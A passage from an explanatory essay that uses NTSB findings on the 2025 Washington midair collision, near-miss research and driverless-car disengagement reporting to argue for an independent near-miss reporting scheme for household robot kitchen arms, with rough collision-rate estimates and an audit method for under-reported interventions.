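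Some staff were afraid to speak up, and one safety specialist would talk to investigators only after retiring. Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the board that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. People may still not file reports if their managers object, even when the scheme promises not to punish them.

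The information also did not reach people who could have used it. PSA Airlines had no access to the radar data on close encounters. The Army had a near-miss reporting tool, but its local pilots did not use it, and the Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Helicopter operators generally did not know that they were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures after finding out.

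The FAA's head accepted the criticism in May 2026. Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026) quotes prepared testimony that the problem "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the collision to several causes, including the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review its data or act on recommendations, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the tower's heavy workload.

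The FAA removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts in March 2025, but broader changes have been slower. In September 2026, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). A National Academies committee found in November that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or to check whether its fixes worked (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*). By then the FAA had another incident at the same airport to look into, in which an airplane took off in August as the president's helicopter was approaching (WTOP News, 2026, *Investigators look at why a plane was allowed to take off*).

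### Could anyone have predicted the collision?

The radar data also allow a rough extrapolation, which I include only as an illustration. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on the two routes nearest the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times. (The published monthly averages, 65.6 and 5.6, fit a period of 62 months, not the 86 months stated, so the calculation uses the counts.)

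Suppose that a distance of 50 feet or less means a collision, and that the number of encounters within a distance $d$ follows

$$N(d) = 348\left(\frac{d}{500}\right)^k.$$

Halving the distance from 1,000 to 500 feet cut the count by a factor of 11.7. This gives $k = \log_2 11.7 \approx 3.55$. If the same trend continues down to 50 feet,

$$N(50) = 348 \times 0.1^{3.55} \approx 0.1.$$

This would be about one collision in 70 years.

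Now suppose that within 500 feet, nobody manages to steer clear and the aircraft pass each other at random. One aircraft is then like a dart thrown at a target centred on the other. The chance of landing within a distance $d$ of the centre grows with the area of the circle, so $k = 2$ and

$$N(50) = 348 \times 0.1^2 \approx 3.5,$$

or about one collision every two years.

The estimates differ by a factor of 35, although both start from the same 348 encounters. The steep drop between 1,000 and 500 feet suggests that altitude limits and alert pilots were keeping aircraft apart. It does not show whether they would still do so at 100 feet, where a crew watching the wrong aircraft has no chance to correct the mistake. The same weakness made the extreme value estimates for the kitchen arm so sensitive to the shape of the curve.

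The one collision in the period is consistent with a wide range of true averages. If the true average were 0.1, the chance of at least one collision would be 9%, and if it were 3.5, the chance of one or none would be 14%.

But the FAA did not need a precise forecast. Even one collision in 70 years is a lot for a single stretch of river when it could kill everyone on an airliner, and moving a helicopter route is a small change by comparison. The close encounters were most useful as a reason to check the chart, from which anyone could have worked out the 75-foot gap.

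### Near-misses that make people bolder

People may also have been less worried because nothing had gone wrong. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people judged a manager much more favourably when a risky decision ended in a near-miss than when it ended in failure. In a simulated space mission, people who knew about earlier near-misses took more risks than those who did not.

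The effect depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became bolder when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more likely to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A parent who reads "blade passed 3 centimetres from your child's hand" may therefore be more likely to take precautions than one who reads "knife motion completed, no contact".

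Homendy describes something similar at the Washington tower. Controllers came to rely on pilots to keep their own aircraft apart because it had worked so often, and some helicopter crews had got into the habit of saying they could see an airplane before they had found it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, called such gradual acceptance of lower standards the normalization of deviance.

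It is reasonable to draw some comfort from a near-miss that ends well, but it is a mistake to consider only the outcome and forget how often near-misses occur. Suppose the parents expect the arm to pass a knife close to someone once a month, and think the chance of contact on each close pass is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Then they see ten close passes in one month, all without contact.

| | Before that month | After it |
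|---|---|---|
| Probability that the chance of contact is 10% | 50% | 28% |
| Average chance of contact per close pass | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Close passes expected per month | 1 | 10 |
| Contacts expected per month | 0.055 | 0.35 |

The ten safe outcomes are good reason to think that each close pass is less dangerous than the parents feared. But if the arm keeps making ten a month, the expected number of contacts is more than six times what it was before. A monthly summary for parents should therefore lead with the number of close passes rather than the number that ended safely.

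### What robot manufacturers could copy

The closest existing model for a robot scheme is probably the one for drones. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* extends the protections of ASRS to drone operators, and NASA has a separate report form for them. NASA also runs a similar system for railway workers. A scheme for household robots could use several features of aviation reporting, including some that aviation lacked before the collision.

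Manufacturers would first have to agree on what counts as a near-miss. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that estimates of close encounters near the airport conflicted and that no standard definition existed. The same radar data gave either 15,214 encounters or 85, depending on the definition. For kitchen robot arms, a near-miss might be defined as a blade moving within 20 centimetres of a person.

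They would also need to report exposure, such as the number of knife motions near people, so that others can compare rates as well as totals.

The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database and prompt notice to everyone involved. In April 2026, a House bill included sections on close encounters, notification and data analysis (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Notification would be useful for robots too, because manufacturers often buy the same parts. If one company's arm fails to detect ceramic knives, every company using the same camera software should be told. Otherwise the warning stays inside one company, as it did before the TWA crash.

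The reports should go to an independent organisation that doesn't sell robots or punish the people who report. A regulator or a charge on each robot sold could fund it. It would need more power than NASA has. The controllers near Washington told the right people about the danger and got no answer. A robot scheme could require manufacturers to reply to every alert within 30 days, say what they will change or why they won't, and publish the reply. Someone would also have to check later that the change had worked.

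### Who owns the log

Aviation relies on voluntary reports partly because many mistakes leave no other record. A kitchen arm can record every close pass automatically, which removes the bias that comes from depending on people's willingness to report. But people still notice things that sensors don't record. Pilots and controllers near Washington wrote about garbled radio calls and about one controller doing two jobs, neither of which shows up in the distance between two aircraft. A parent might similarly report that they no longer press the stop button because the arm takes so long to restart.

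The larger difference is who controls the evidence. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's permission. A family can describe what happened in its kitchen, but the video and force readings may be on the manufacturer's servers. If the manufacturer decides which events to share, the pooled data will probably leave out the most embarrassing ones. If the family agrees, the arm should therefore automatically send every event that meets the shared definition to the independent organisation.

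Confidentiality is also harder to protect. NASA can remove the names from a written account and destroy the original. Video of a family's kitchen is much harder to make anonymous, and engineers need the recording to replay a near-miss. One compromise is to keep the images in the home and share only the positions of the arm, the object and the people's bodies, which are often enough for a replay. But without the images, reviewers would struggle to notice recognition errors, such as a knife identified as a spoon.

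Fear of punishment can keep the people around a robot from reporting near-misses. A father may not want to report that he left a child alone with the arm, and an engineer may not want to admit to a faulty update. They need protection like that given to pilots who report near-misses. A company that reports a defect and then keeps selling the arm unchanged should not get this protection, or companies could use the scheme to avoid responsibility.

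### What happens when companies count interventions

Driverless cars show how difficult it is to make interventions public. For years, California required companies testing these cars to report how often the self-driving software disengaged, either because it failed or because the driver had to take over for safety. Companies decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. The main federal reporting order, issued by the road safety regulator NHTSA in 2021, covers crashes and does not require companies to count takeovers.

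If companies report only crashes, the early warnings from near-misses and takeovers are lost. But if the public ranks companies by takeovers, a company can improve its rank by testing on easier roads, classing more takeovers as unnecessary, or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which makes testing more dangerous. Similarly, a maker of robotic kitchen arms could reduce the number of interventions by making the stop button less convenient, without making the arm any safer.

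An audit can reveal this. Reviewers take a random sample of recordings, find the dangerous moments themselves and check how many of them had led to an intervention or a report. Dividing the number of reported dangers by that share gives an estimate of the real number:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments reported | 100 | 60 |
| Share of dangerous moments that get reported, from the audit | 80% | 40% |
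| Estimated dangerous moments | 125 | 150 |

Reports fell by 40% while danger rose by 20%. A regulator that looked only at the first row would praise the manufacturer for April. Rewarding a high share in the second row would be better, because the manufacturer would then gain nothing by discouraging parents from pressing stop.
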